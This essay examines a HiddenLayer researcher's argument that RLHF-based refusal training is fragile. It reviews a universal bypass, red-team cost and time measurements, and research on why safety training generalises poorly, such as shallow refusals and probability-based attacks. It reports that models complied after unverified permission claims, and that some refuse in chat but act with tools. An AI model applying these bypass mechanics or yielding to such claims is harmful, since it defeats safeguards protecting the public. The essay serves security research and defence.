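# Jason Martin's argument that RLHF-based model alignment is fragile

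## Who Jason Martin is and what they argue

Jason Martin is an AI security researcher and the director of adversarial research at HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems. Since April 2025 Martin has argued, mostly in posts written with colleagues, that training language models to refuse harmful requests is not enough to make them safe. AI companies do much of this training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. Martin and three colleagues found an input that got past this training on models from eight makers, and concluded that some of the protection has to come from separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs.

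HiddenLayer's *Advancing the Science of AI Security* lists Martin in a research team of ten. *Jason Martin*, a page on the inventor-ranking site Patent Leaderboard, shows five HiddenLayer patents issued to Martin in 2025. Two cover "sidecars" for generative models, meaning separate processes that run alongside the main program. The earlier of the two dates from February 2025, two months before the bypass came out. Patents take much longer than that to be granted, so Martin and HiddenLayer were already working on protection outside the model before the bypass. HiddenLayer has a commercial stake in the idea. The company raised $100 million in September 2026, according to Arghire (2026) in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*.

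A Jason Martin also worked at Intel Labs and was named by Intel as its principal investigator in GARD, a programme on attacks that deceive machine-learning systems, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. This may be the same person, since the subject is close to Martin's present one, but HiddenLayer's team page lists only names and titles and doesn't confirm it.

### How developers train a model to refuse

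IBM's *What is LLM alignment?* defines alignment as making the outputs of a large language model (LLM) consistent with human values, and notes that most efforts aim at some version of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Refusal falls under harmlessness and is trained late, after the model has acquired most of its knowledge.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label anything, since the text itself supplies the right answer. The resulting model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Policy Puppetry*, the engineer sushantvema's (2025) notes on a HiddenLayer webinar, records the webinar's example of the request "Teach me about generative AI". A model that has only been pretrained may continue the sentence with something like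 "so that I can pass my test tomorrow".

Developers then train the model on conversations with marked user and assistant roles, and it starts to behave like a chatbot. They also try to teach it an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) outrank whatever a user types or a document contains.

RLHF usually follows. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one. From these choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual formulation, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean a coin toss and a large gap means near certainty. The developers then adjust the chatbot to make this quantity as large as possible:

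average of r − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The first term rewards answers that raters would like. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's word choices have drifted from those of the model before RLHF, and the number β sets the weight of the penalty for that drift. If raters consistently prefer a polite refusal to working instructions for a bomb, refusals score higher and the model produces them more often.

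RLHF is one of several ways to get this result. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Adam Gleave of the safety research group FAR.AI also mentions Anthropic's constitutional approach, in which a model judges answers against written principles, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about the safety rules before it answers. "Refusal training" covers all of these. All of them change how likely an answer is, but none forbids it as a line of code could, and none reliably removes the knowledge behind it.

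A jailbreak, or bypass, exploits this with an input that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. According to sushantvema's notes, the webinar's presenters described it as closing the gap between what a model will do and what it can do. The more capable the model, the more refused material a jailbreak can get from it. A universal jailbreak works for many kinds of harmful request on one model, and a transferable one works on many different models. HiddenLayer's researchers say most earlier jailbreaks were neither.

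HiddenLayer's staff often write "prompt injection" where others would write "jailbreak", because the meaning of "prompt injection" has broadened. In the strict sense, it is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. HiddenLayer's *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs* traces the term to September 2022, when it had roughly that meaning, and describes how it came to cover any attack made through a prompt. In *AI jailbreak*, IBM's Krantz and Jonker instead treat jailbreaking as the broader category and list prompt injection as one technique for it.

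### What Martin said, and what others said

The argument first appeared on April 24, 2025, in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, a post by Conor McCauley, Kenneth Yeung, Jason Martin and Kasimir Schulz that announced the bypass. The post doesn't distinguish between its authors' views, so Martin shares responsibility for its claims, but no particular phrase can be attributed to Martin individually.

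Martin's own words come from a press article that ran in Forbes as *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025) and also on the site TechSpective. It quotes two sentences from him, "The vulnerability is rooted deep in the model's training data" and "It's not as easy to fix as a simple code flaw." Elsewhere in the article, McCauley describes the team's surprise when the same input worked on nearly every other model. Malcolm Harkins, the company's chief trust and security officer, warns about chatbots in healthcare, and its chief executive, Chris Sestito, urges companies and governments to adopt dedicated AI security products. The journalist wrote the subheading "RLHF Is Not a Silver Bullet", the line readers are most likely to mistake for a summary of Martin's view.

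Even the two quoted sentences may not be entirely Martin's own. Five days later, Kristin Sestito (2025) used nearly the same wording in *Universal Bypass Discovery*, a post on the company's site, without naming Martin. Either Sestito borrowed the wording or the company had an agreed way of describing the problem.

Martin moderated the webinar on May 8, 2025, and Schulz and Harkins were the speakers. According to notes by sushantvema, an attendee, the presentation included the claim that practically speaking "this can't be patched". The notes are not a transcript, and they don't identify who said this. The answers attributed to Martin in the notes are about attack technique, and none addresses whether better training could fix the problem.

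Martin then appeared on Ben Lorica's podcast, *The Data Exchange*, in May 2025 and again in February 2026. These interviews should be the best source for Martin's reasoning, but only short episode summaries are available. The summary of the first, *Beyond Guardrails*, has one sentence introducing Martin and one about the bypass. The summary of the second, *Securing the "YOLO" Era of AI Agents*, is a single sentence saying that the episode discusses the security of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. The summaries show that Martin kept speaking on the subject, but they don't quote Martin and give very little detail about what was said.

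The second episode accompanies *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026), a February 3 post that Martin co-wrote. The post faults OpenClaw for leaving security decisions to the model. This extends the argument from what a model writes to what it does on someone's computer. The criticism is now aimed at people who build systems on top of models at least as much as at those who train them.

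Later statements of the argument come from HiddenLayer. In its September 2026 funding announcement, the company wrote that "AI cannot be made trustworthy through design-time principles alone". Around the same time, its news page promoted a podcast in which Chris Sestito discusses why a jailbreak published "two years ago" still works on every major model. The claim that it still works on every major model is much stronger than either of Martin's two sentences, and Martin did not make it.

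### The argument step by step

Put together from these statements, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies rely on training to make their models refuse harmful requests.
2. One bypass worked on models from many companies.
3. So the fault lies in training methods and data that the companies share, and not in one product.
4. So the fault is hard to patch.
5. So protection must also come from outside the model.

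The premise about training is true to the extent that all the major developers train their models to refuse. Much of the disagreement between HiddenLayer and the labs is about whether the labs rely on training alone.

The same bypass works on models from eight companies, which suggests a shared fault. This inference is reasonable, since it would be odd if eight companies had made unrelated mistakes that happened to coincide. But it doesn't identify the common cause, and the statements differ on it. Martin, as quoted, places the weakness in the training data. The April post describes a "systemic weakness" in how many models are trained in one place and flaws in both data and methods in another, while its introduction singles out RLHF.

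The difference affects what a developer should do. If the problem starts in the pretraining data, RLHF did not fully correct it, and cleaner data or a more thorough correction might help. If RLHF itself is at fault, a different method of refusal training might do better. McCauley and colleagues report in the post that the bypass transfers across "alignment approaches", which is some evidence against the second reading. If different methods fail on the same input, RLHF in particular is probably not to blame. The argument is better read as being about refusal training in general, even though it is usually described as being about RLHF.

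Kristin Sestito gives the fullest explanation of why a shared fault would be hard to patch. A developer can retrain the model against the specific trick, but this tends to become "whack-a-mole" and can make the model worse at legitimate tasks. The developer can also try to filter the offending material out of the training data, which Sestito says has proved infeasible for other kinds of unwanted content. The webinar added practical reasons: retraining takes months, a new model changes how customers' applications behave, and a new attack is likely as soon as the update comes out. Companies that release their models' weights for download also cannot recall the copies already in use.

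"Hard to patch" could mean two things, though, and the April evidence doesn't support them equally. It could mean that developers will struggle to stop this particular bypass, but the webinar's presenters themselves conceded that companies serving their models online could block specific attacks at the point of access. It could also mean that developers will struggle to stop the whole class of such bypasses, because after each fix attackers find another way in. The argument depends on this second claim, which a single bypass can't establish. That would take a record of fixes and of what attackers did next.

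The conclusion holds even if patching is easier than HiddenLayer's staff believe. If a fix takes months, the model is exposed in the meantime, and that alone is a reason to put something in front of it. But the conclusion depends on a premise that the list leaves out, which is that the outside layer doesn't fail on the same inputs as the model. This isn't obvious, because a classifier (a model trained to sort inputs or outputs into allowed and disallowed) is also a product of training, and Martin and co-authors concede in the OpenClaw post that attackers can often fool a language model set up to judge inputs.

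### Three strengths of claim

The April post makes three claims of different strength, and people who quote it tend to conflate them. The mildest is that there are "inherent flaws in solely relying on RLHF". The conclusion makes a stronger claim, that there are "many fundamental flaws in the data and methods" developers use to train and align models. The strongest is in the discussion of practical consequences, where McCauley and colleagues call LLMs "incapable of truly self-monitoring for dangerous content" and, in the same sentence, recommend HiddenLayer's own platform.

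A lab would accept Martin's claim about relying solely on RLHF, and would probably add that it doesn't do so. On The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave described labs combining refusal training with monitors on the input, the model's written reasoning and the output, along with probes that read the model's internal activity and later reviews of user accounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading labs, describes security practices for the model, the guardrails around it, the software that runs it as an agent, and the tools it can use. As a warning against relying on RLHF alone, Martin's conclusion is close to common ground. It applies more strongly to businesses that build products on these models and assume the maker has dealt with safety. The webinar ended by advising such developers not to depend solely on the model provider.

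Labs would respond more grudgingly to the claim about fundamental flaws. Few people at a lab would deny that current training has flaws, or that some of them are common to the whole industry, but there would be a dispute over the word "fundamental". Most labs could agree with the claim if it means only that the methods used in spring 2025 were not good enough. The claim is serious if it means that more and better refusal training will always leave holes worth worrying about, and whether that is true depends on how models trained since April 2025 have held up.

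A lab would reject the claim that models are incapable of monitoring themselves, and on the April evidence it would be right to. A successful bypass shows only that a model's self-monitoring failed on that input, and the refusals that the bypass had to get around are evidence that the model has some. Gleave also observes that even when attackers jailbreak a model, they find it very hard to stop it from mentioning, in its written reasoning, the harmful thing it is about to do. So something in the model registers the danger, though it takes an outside monitor reading that reasoning to act on it. The word "truly" in the post could be read to mean that no model monitors itself without fail. That claim is much easier to defend, but it is roughly the same as the mildest one.

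## What red-team tests show about safety-trained models

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Martin and colleagues' bypass was a red-team demonstration that a jailbreak existed. Other testers have since measured how much time or money it takes to find one, and how often attacks succeed. Those measurements matter more than the demonstration for the claim that refusal training will always leave weaknesses worth worrying about.

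### The April 2025 test

McCauley and colleagues at HiddenLayer tried their bypass on 21 models from eight providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral) and marked all 21 as bypassed. The bypass worked on three of them, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, only after "minor adjustments". These are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the researchers describe the more advanced ones as slightly more resilient. But DeepSeek's R1 is also a reasoning model and needed no adjustments, so reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

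The results table has a yes for every model but no figures. The post includes sample outputs for seven models, but not the number of attempts or the attack success rate (the share of attempts that get past the safeguards). It also doesn't report any check of whether the harmful answers were accurate. The post uses "all" models in some places and "almost all" in others, and Kristin Sestito's later post uses "nearly all".

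Even so, a single counterexample shows that the training failed to achieve its goal, since the post describes the models as trained never to produce such content under any circumstances. The spread across eight providers suggests a shared gap, and independent evidence of one came a day later from the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software vulnerabilities. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two other jailbreaks that affected a number of AI services.

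The test can't show how often the bypass works. If the bypass succeeds on a given model with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at only 5%, twenty tries produce at least one success about 64% of the time, and the table would then have the same "yes" as for a model that fails every time. This difference matters a great deal to a company that wants to know whether its new model is safer than the old one, though a patient attacker may not care about it.

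The test also doesn't show how hard the bypass was to find or what harm it could cause. The post warns that anyone with a keyboard can now ask how to enrich uranium, but a jailbroken model can give a confident answer that is wrong.

### What it takes to break a model

The best-known measurements of the effort needed to jailbreak a model come from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, in some cases before release. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December talk, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Davies counted only universal jailbreaks in a demanding sense, meaning reusable methods that get accurate help with a harmful process over many exchanges,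 not just a single toxic reply.

The team had still broken every model it tried. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) gives the same two findings from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*: a 40-fold improvement and a vulnerability in every system.

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The time needed depends on who is attacking, and this team had been practising for two years. It also depends heavily on the target. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about half an hour and others about five hours. According to the talk's published summary, models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

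The institute's 2026 results don't continue the steep rise. In April its researchers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked. The think tank CNAS (2026), citing the model card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reports that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days.

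OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, is the most instructive case. Penligent, a security vendor, reports in its summary of OpenAI's system card that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but the institute expected more red-teaming to find similar ones. HiddenLayer's "hard to patch" claim needed a record of fixes and new attacks, and this is close to one.

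Defences may have improved between 2025 and 2026 even though they held attackers off for seven hours in the first year and six in the second, because the models, the types of harm and the attackers' tools were all different. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A defence that lasts the same number of hours against better tools has improved. Davies had expected something like this, saying in the talk that whenever defenders made progress, attackers developed more sophisticated methods.

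FAR.AI measures cost in dollars instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, used software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. The technical paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports a sample of 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts.

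The dollar figure is the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by trying combinations at random. It equals the price of one try divided by the share of tries that succeed, so if one combination in a hundred works, the average cost is that of a hundred tries. The figure was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for hacking alone, and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could only estimate a minimum for those two, about $14,000.

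GPT-5.6 resisted FAR.AI's search, although the UK institute had broken its safeguards in every round of testing before launch. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had mitigated the institute's specific attacks by release, and a random search through common techniques is much less effective than a team that learns from each failure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that its figures assume a low-effort attacker, and that for some models expert guidance multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back. The $14,000 is best read as what it would cost someone without much skill to find one way past the safeguards.

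Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models in *Proprietary Problems* (2026). Single-message attacks succeeded between about 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the range was about 8% to 88%. A test that stops at the first refusal can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. But these rates are averages over particular sets of attack strategies and requests, which include profanity and specialised advice as well as more serious matters, so the rates don't measure the chance that a given attacker gets a weapon recipe.

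### Whether rising cost answers Martin

Red-team tests mostly qualify the argument. The April 2025 post said attackers now had a "point-and-shoot approach" that worked against any model and took no complex knowledge. That still fit Grok 4.5 in mid-2026, when FAR.AI found that some successful attacks used parts a person could find online in about fifteen minutes. It does not fit Claude Fable 5 well, since an expert government team spent hours and then days attacking that model. The differences between companies also weaken the idea of a single industry-wide fault, because some developers have done far more than others since April 2025 to address whatever weakness they shared.

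But the fact that attacks take longer doesn't refute Martin's conclusion, because the reason they take longer matters. Davies credits targeted investment by the companies, such as in separate classifiers around the model and additional training for robustness. The 40-fold improvement is evidence for Martin if most of the extra hours came from classifiers, and evidence against him if most came from training. The institute and FAR.AI both attacked whole systems, so their figures can't show how much each measure contributed.

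Davies rules out the explanation that smarter models resist attack better because they understand when someone is trying to misuse them. In data from a red-teaming competition the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a science benchmark accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The contrast between biology and other harms on the same model also suggests that this explanation is wrong. General refusal training presumably covered both, but it lasted about 10 minutes where the company had made no special effort.

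The best evidence against Martin's argument comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), which says that the model was trained with new safety techniques and is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. This is a developer's judgement of its own product, but it rests partly on external testing, and such progress would be unexpected on a strong reading of Martin's argument. A proper test would run the same attacks on the same model with and without the safeguards outside the model. Users can run models with downloadable weights without those safeguards, but such models aren't a fair substitute because an attacker who holds the weights can also train the refusals away.

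FAR.AI sounds more optimistic than Davies about fixing the weaknesses that remain. It says that every weakness it found already has a known defence, and that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology". Davies thinks the field is a long way from solving the problem. Both can be right, because FAR.AI is describing common attacks that a diligent company can block, while Davies is describing dedicated adversaries who invent new ones. Martin's argument is much stronger when applied to such adversaries.

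### Whether old jailbreaks still work

Chris Sestito's claim that a publicly available jailbreak still works on every major model would, if true, undo much of this qualification, because it would mean that models had hardly become harder to jailbreak. But the podcast description on HiddenLayer's news page doesn't name the jailbreak or mention a test. The description's "two years ago" also doesn't quite fit the April 2025 bypass, which was only about 17 months old in September 2026, though the writer may have rounded up. An earlier jailbreak is less likely, because HiddenLayer presented the April bypass as the first to work on almost all leading models.

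Other people's tests count against the claim as worded. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which used software from the AI Security Lab at the research institute AI4I, ran four families of automated attack on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three judge models decided by majority vote whether each apparent success was real. Fixed disguises for a harmful request, which an attacker can copy from a web page, had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt to the model's replies. The study didn't test HiddenLayer's bypass, but that bypass is a fixed input published in 2025, so it is more like the attacks that failed.

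Some old jailbreaks still work, though. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, reruns known exploits on current models and publishes the results. In September 2026, its *LLM Rankings* showed 492 successes in 1,385 attempts on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, or 36%. The rate was 34% for Grok 4.20 and 18% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most attempts on each model failed, but the results show that publishing a jailbreak doesn't get it fixed everywhere. Sestito's more modest prediction in the April 2025 Forbes article, that many more bypasses would continue to surface, has held up well.

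Jailbreaks found on one model also still work on others. In CyberScoop's podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026), Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University and Gray Swan discusses jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and then used directly on leading commercial systems. This makes attacks easier in a way that hours of testing don't measure, since an attacker can practise on a private copy where no company is watching. The episode summary doesn't date these jailbreaks, so they aren't evidence about the newest models in particular. Fredrikson also discusses models that refuse a harmful request in conversation but carry it out once they have tools, which is the situation Martin and co-authors worried about with OpenClaw.

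### From harmful output to harm

A successful jailbreak produces text or code. Whether anyone comes to harm depends on who has it and what they can do with it.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, studied prompt logs that real attackers had left on computers. Its report *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, describes no sophisticated jailbreaks. The attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the models complied. One model objected that a bulk-mail scheme was close to phishing, then dropped the objection after a single unverified claim about where the addresses came from. Another objected to a person building tools to knock websites offline, but only after it had supplied the basic ones. The logs come from attackers careless enough to leave them, so they may overstate how crude attackers are. They also mostly concern programming and security work,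 where an honest request and a malicious one can look identical.

The Talos findings only partly support Martin's argument. They show that refusals can be bypassed with less effort than any jailbreak test would suggest. But the models often failed because they couldn't verify a story they were told, and an outside filter reading the same conversation can't verify it either.

Talos also found that attackers' results depended largely on their skill. Novices got tools that worked to some extent but struggled to fix or extend them, while experts built highly effective systems. There is similar evidence from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The help may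 still have had some value, and newer models may do better. But the result does mean that a screenshot of a model explaining how to grow a pathogen, like those that accompany many jailbreak announcements, is weak evidence that a novice could now do it.

Hacking is different because a model's output can be used directly as a weapon, and a novice doesn't have to carry out the steps by hand if an agent can do so. According to Penligent, the jailbreaks that the UK institute found for GPT-5.6 let the model work at length on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and didn't appear to reduce its performance on public hacking benchmarks.

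Even in hacking, people disagree about what counts as a dangerous jailbreak. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* recounts that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 over an alleged jailbreak. The model had refused one request about insecure code and complied with a differently worded one. The security researcher Katie Moussouris told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" for defensive work (quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic has since restored access and published an early draft of a scale for grading jailbreak severity.

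## Why safety training leaves gaps

HiddenLayer attributes its bypass to a weakness many models share in how they learn from instructions and policies, but neither its April 2025 post nor Kristin Sestito's later one reports an experiment that isolates the cause. The vulnerability centre CERT/CC also inferred a "systemic weakness", because the two jailbreaks it described worked on several models with almost identical wording. A proper test would involve training two copies of a model that differ only in the suspect data or method, then attacking both. Other researchers have come closer to this, and their results support the idea of a shared weakness better than HiddenLayer's posts do.

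### Conflicting aims and limited coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes of these gaps that researchers still cite, one of which it calls "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, but also to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a request that puts these aims in conflict, and the model sometimes complies. The RLHF formula contains a version of this conflict because it penalizes the model for drifting from what it was before RLHF, and a bigger model or more data doesn't remove that penalty.

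The other cause is "mismatched generalization". Safety training covers far fewer situations than pretraining, so a model can understand some requests that nobody has taught it to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 attack methods, many designed around these two ideas, on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming material. For every request, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude v1.3. When they altered the part of an attack that matters according to the theory, its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% in one case and from 25% to zero in another.

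Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Wei and colleagues found that every role-play attack on it failed but other attacks still got through, which is the "whack-a-mole" effect that Sestito described two years later. They also found that GPT-4 answered some disguised requests that the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand, so added capability had opened a new gap. They concluded that scaling up won't fix the problem and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. That fits Davies's later finding that a model's scientific ability explains little of its resistance to attack.

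Wei and colleagues could not see the models' weights or training data, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. In 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still treated it as a hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalization: defences that work against individual techniques can fail against a combination of them.

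### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used open models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, so they could compare each model's word probabilities before and after safety training. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the probabilities differed mostly in the first few tokens of an answer.

A version of Llama 2 without safety training complied with about 69% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers made its answers begin with a stock phrase of refusal, the rate fell to about 2%. A developer can therefore make a model look safe in ordinary tests by changing little more than how its answers start.

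Neither of the usual training methods does much to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers for a model to imitate don't usually write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In RLHF, the reward model scores the chatbot's own answers, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful continuations left to penalise. Those continuations remain probable if something gets the model past the opening. When that happened, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50%.

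Qi and colleagues then trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. Attack success rates fell sharply:

| Test on Llama 2 7B Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already 5 tokens in without a refusal | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already 40 tokens in without a refusal | 57.0% | 4.5% |
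| Automated search for adversarial text | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little general usefulness, with its win rate against an older reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. A modest amount of better training closed much of the gap, which counts against the strong version of Martin's argument. But the automated search still succeeded almost one time in five. The extra training also didn't stop people with access to the weights from training the refusals away, though it sometimes made this less effective. Six small training steps on harmful examples had raised the original model's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, which is hard to explain unless the model already had the knowledge.

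These models were small and are now old. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for the claim, so it is weak evidence about the latest frontier models. Its method trains a model to write an assessment of the request before answering. The effect of the training then spreads across the assessment instead of being concentrated in the opening words.

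### Lowering a probability without removing it

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) argues mathematically that if training makes a behaviour rarer but doesn't remove it, some prompt will bring it back.

In simplified form, treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Before any prompt, the bad component has weight a, so the odds of bad behaviour are a/(1 − a). Now suppose the attacker writes sentences that are each e^b times as probable under the bad component as under the good one. Every such sentence is evidence that the bad component is producing the text, and by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by e^b. After n sentences:

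odds of bad behaviour = a/(1 − a) × e^(bn)

The odds are even when n = ln((1 − a)/a) / b. If a is one in a million and b = 1, n is 13.8, or about 14 sentences. The chance of bad behaviour rises abruptly, from about 0.1% after seven sentences to about 55% after 14 and 99.9% after 21.

If better training then cuts a by a factor of a thousand, to one in a billion, the attacker needs only about 7 more sentences. Each sentence multiplies the attacker's evidence, so the number of sentences needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/a. Having the model draft a thousand answers and picking the best-behaved one also adds about 7 sentences in this theory. In the formula, the model is safe at every prompt length only if a = 0.

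Wolf and colleagues checked the pattern on a version of Llama 2 trained with RLHF. They trained a copy to behave badly, used it to write prompts, and found that the original took on the bad behaviour after roughly three sentences. Their estimates of b ranged from 5 to 20, so the b = 1 used above favours the defender. However, they tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from expert help with a weapon.

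A real model may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that each further sentence of the prompt carries, on average, a minimum amount of evidence. If the difference between the components fades as the prompt gets longer, the attacker needs more text, and the odds may never become even. The theorem also assumes that the bad component stays bad whatever the prompt, but a model trained against jailbreaks might become more likely to refuse as a prompt gets stranger. The attacker also has to find the right sentences, usually without a badly behaved copy of the model to generate them. The theorem concerns only the next sentence of output, whereas serious misuse usually requires a long and accurate answer.

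So the theorem is a good reason not to treat a very low rate of bad behaviour in ordinary use as proof of security. It doesn't show that any particular model has a short, practical jailbreak. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that limiting prompt length may also help.

### How OpenAI has changed its training

OpenAI's work since 2024 addresses several of these weaknesses through training. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave a developer's instructions no more weight than text from strangers. HiddenLayer's diagnosis is similar, but this paper included a controlled comparison. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which lower-ranking text conflicts with the developer's instructions, mostly teaching it to answer as if it had never seen that text. They then compared it with a model trained similarly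 but without those examples.

Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on attack types the researchers had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks. This is evidence that safety training can generalise further than a pessimistic reading of Wei and colleagues suggests. However, the model also became more likely to refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks, and the researchers wrote that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks". A year later, Sestito described HiddenLayer's bypass as the first of its kind "post-instruction hierarchy". The problem was still open in June 2026, when *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) repeated the common diagnosis that models have no way to tell instructions from data. It proposes five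 levels of priority, with heavier training penalties for more serious violations.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) attributed earlier failures to two features of safety training: models had to answer immediately, and they had to infer the rules from labelled examples. OpenAI instead taught its o-series reasoning models the text of the rules and gave them time to apply it. In a published example, o1 decodes a disguised harmful request in its written reasoning, consults the policy and concludes that it should refuse. Wei and colleagues expected safety training to fail on this sort of input, but here the model's extra capability helps the defence. OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. Four months later, HiddenLayer's bypass still worked on o1 after minor adjustments.

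OpenAI then changed what it rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that refusal training is brittle because it teaches a model to judge the user's intent. They show o3 giving a detailed answer to a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics, then refusing to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious. Their alternative scores the answer itself by multiplying its helpfulness by its safety, each rated from 0 to 1. A fully unsafe answer therefore scores zero however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers safe alternatives can still score well.

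Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training on two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. It was safer on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. OpenAI used it in GPT-5. However, a sample of ordinary users' prompts is weak evidence of how well the method would resist a determined attacker. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that is also moving away from bare refusals.

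The latest step is OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Training that achieved this would address mismatched generalization directly, since a model that understood the reason for a rule might apply it to a request unlike any in its training. OpenAI hasn't shown that training can do this. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, the company said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new document and that it is exploring training methods to help them internalise the principles.

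### Whether RLHF in particular is at fault

The best evidence against RLHF specifically is a side result from Wolf and colleagues, who found that b was about five times as large in the RLHF-trained Llama 2 as in the version with only pretraining. RLHF may therefore make bad behaviour rarer (lower a) but easier to single out with a prompt (higher b). As an illustration, if RLHF cut a from one in a thousand to one in a million but raised b from 0.2 to 1, the number of sentences needed for even odds would fall from about 35 to 14, even though the bad behaviour started out rarer. Wolf and colleagues measured only two behaviours and leave the idea as an open conjecture.

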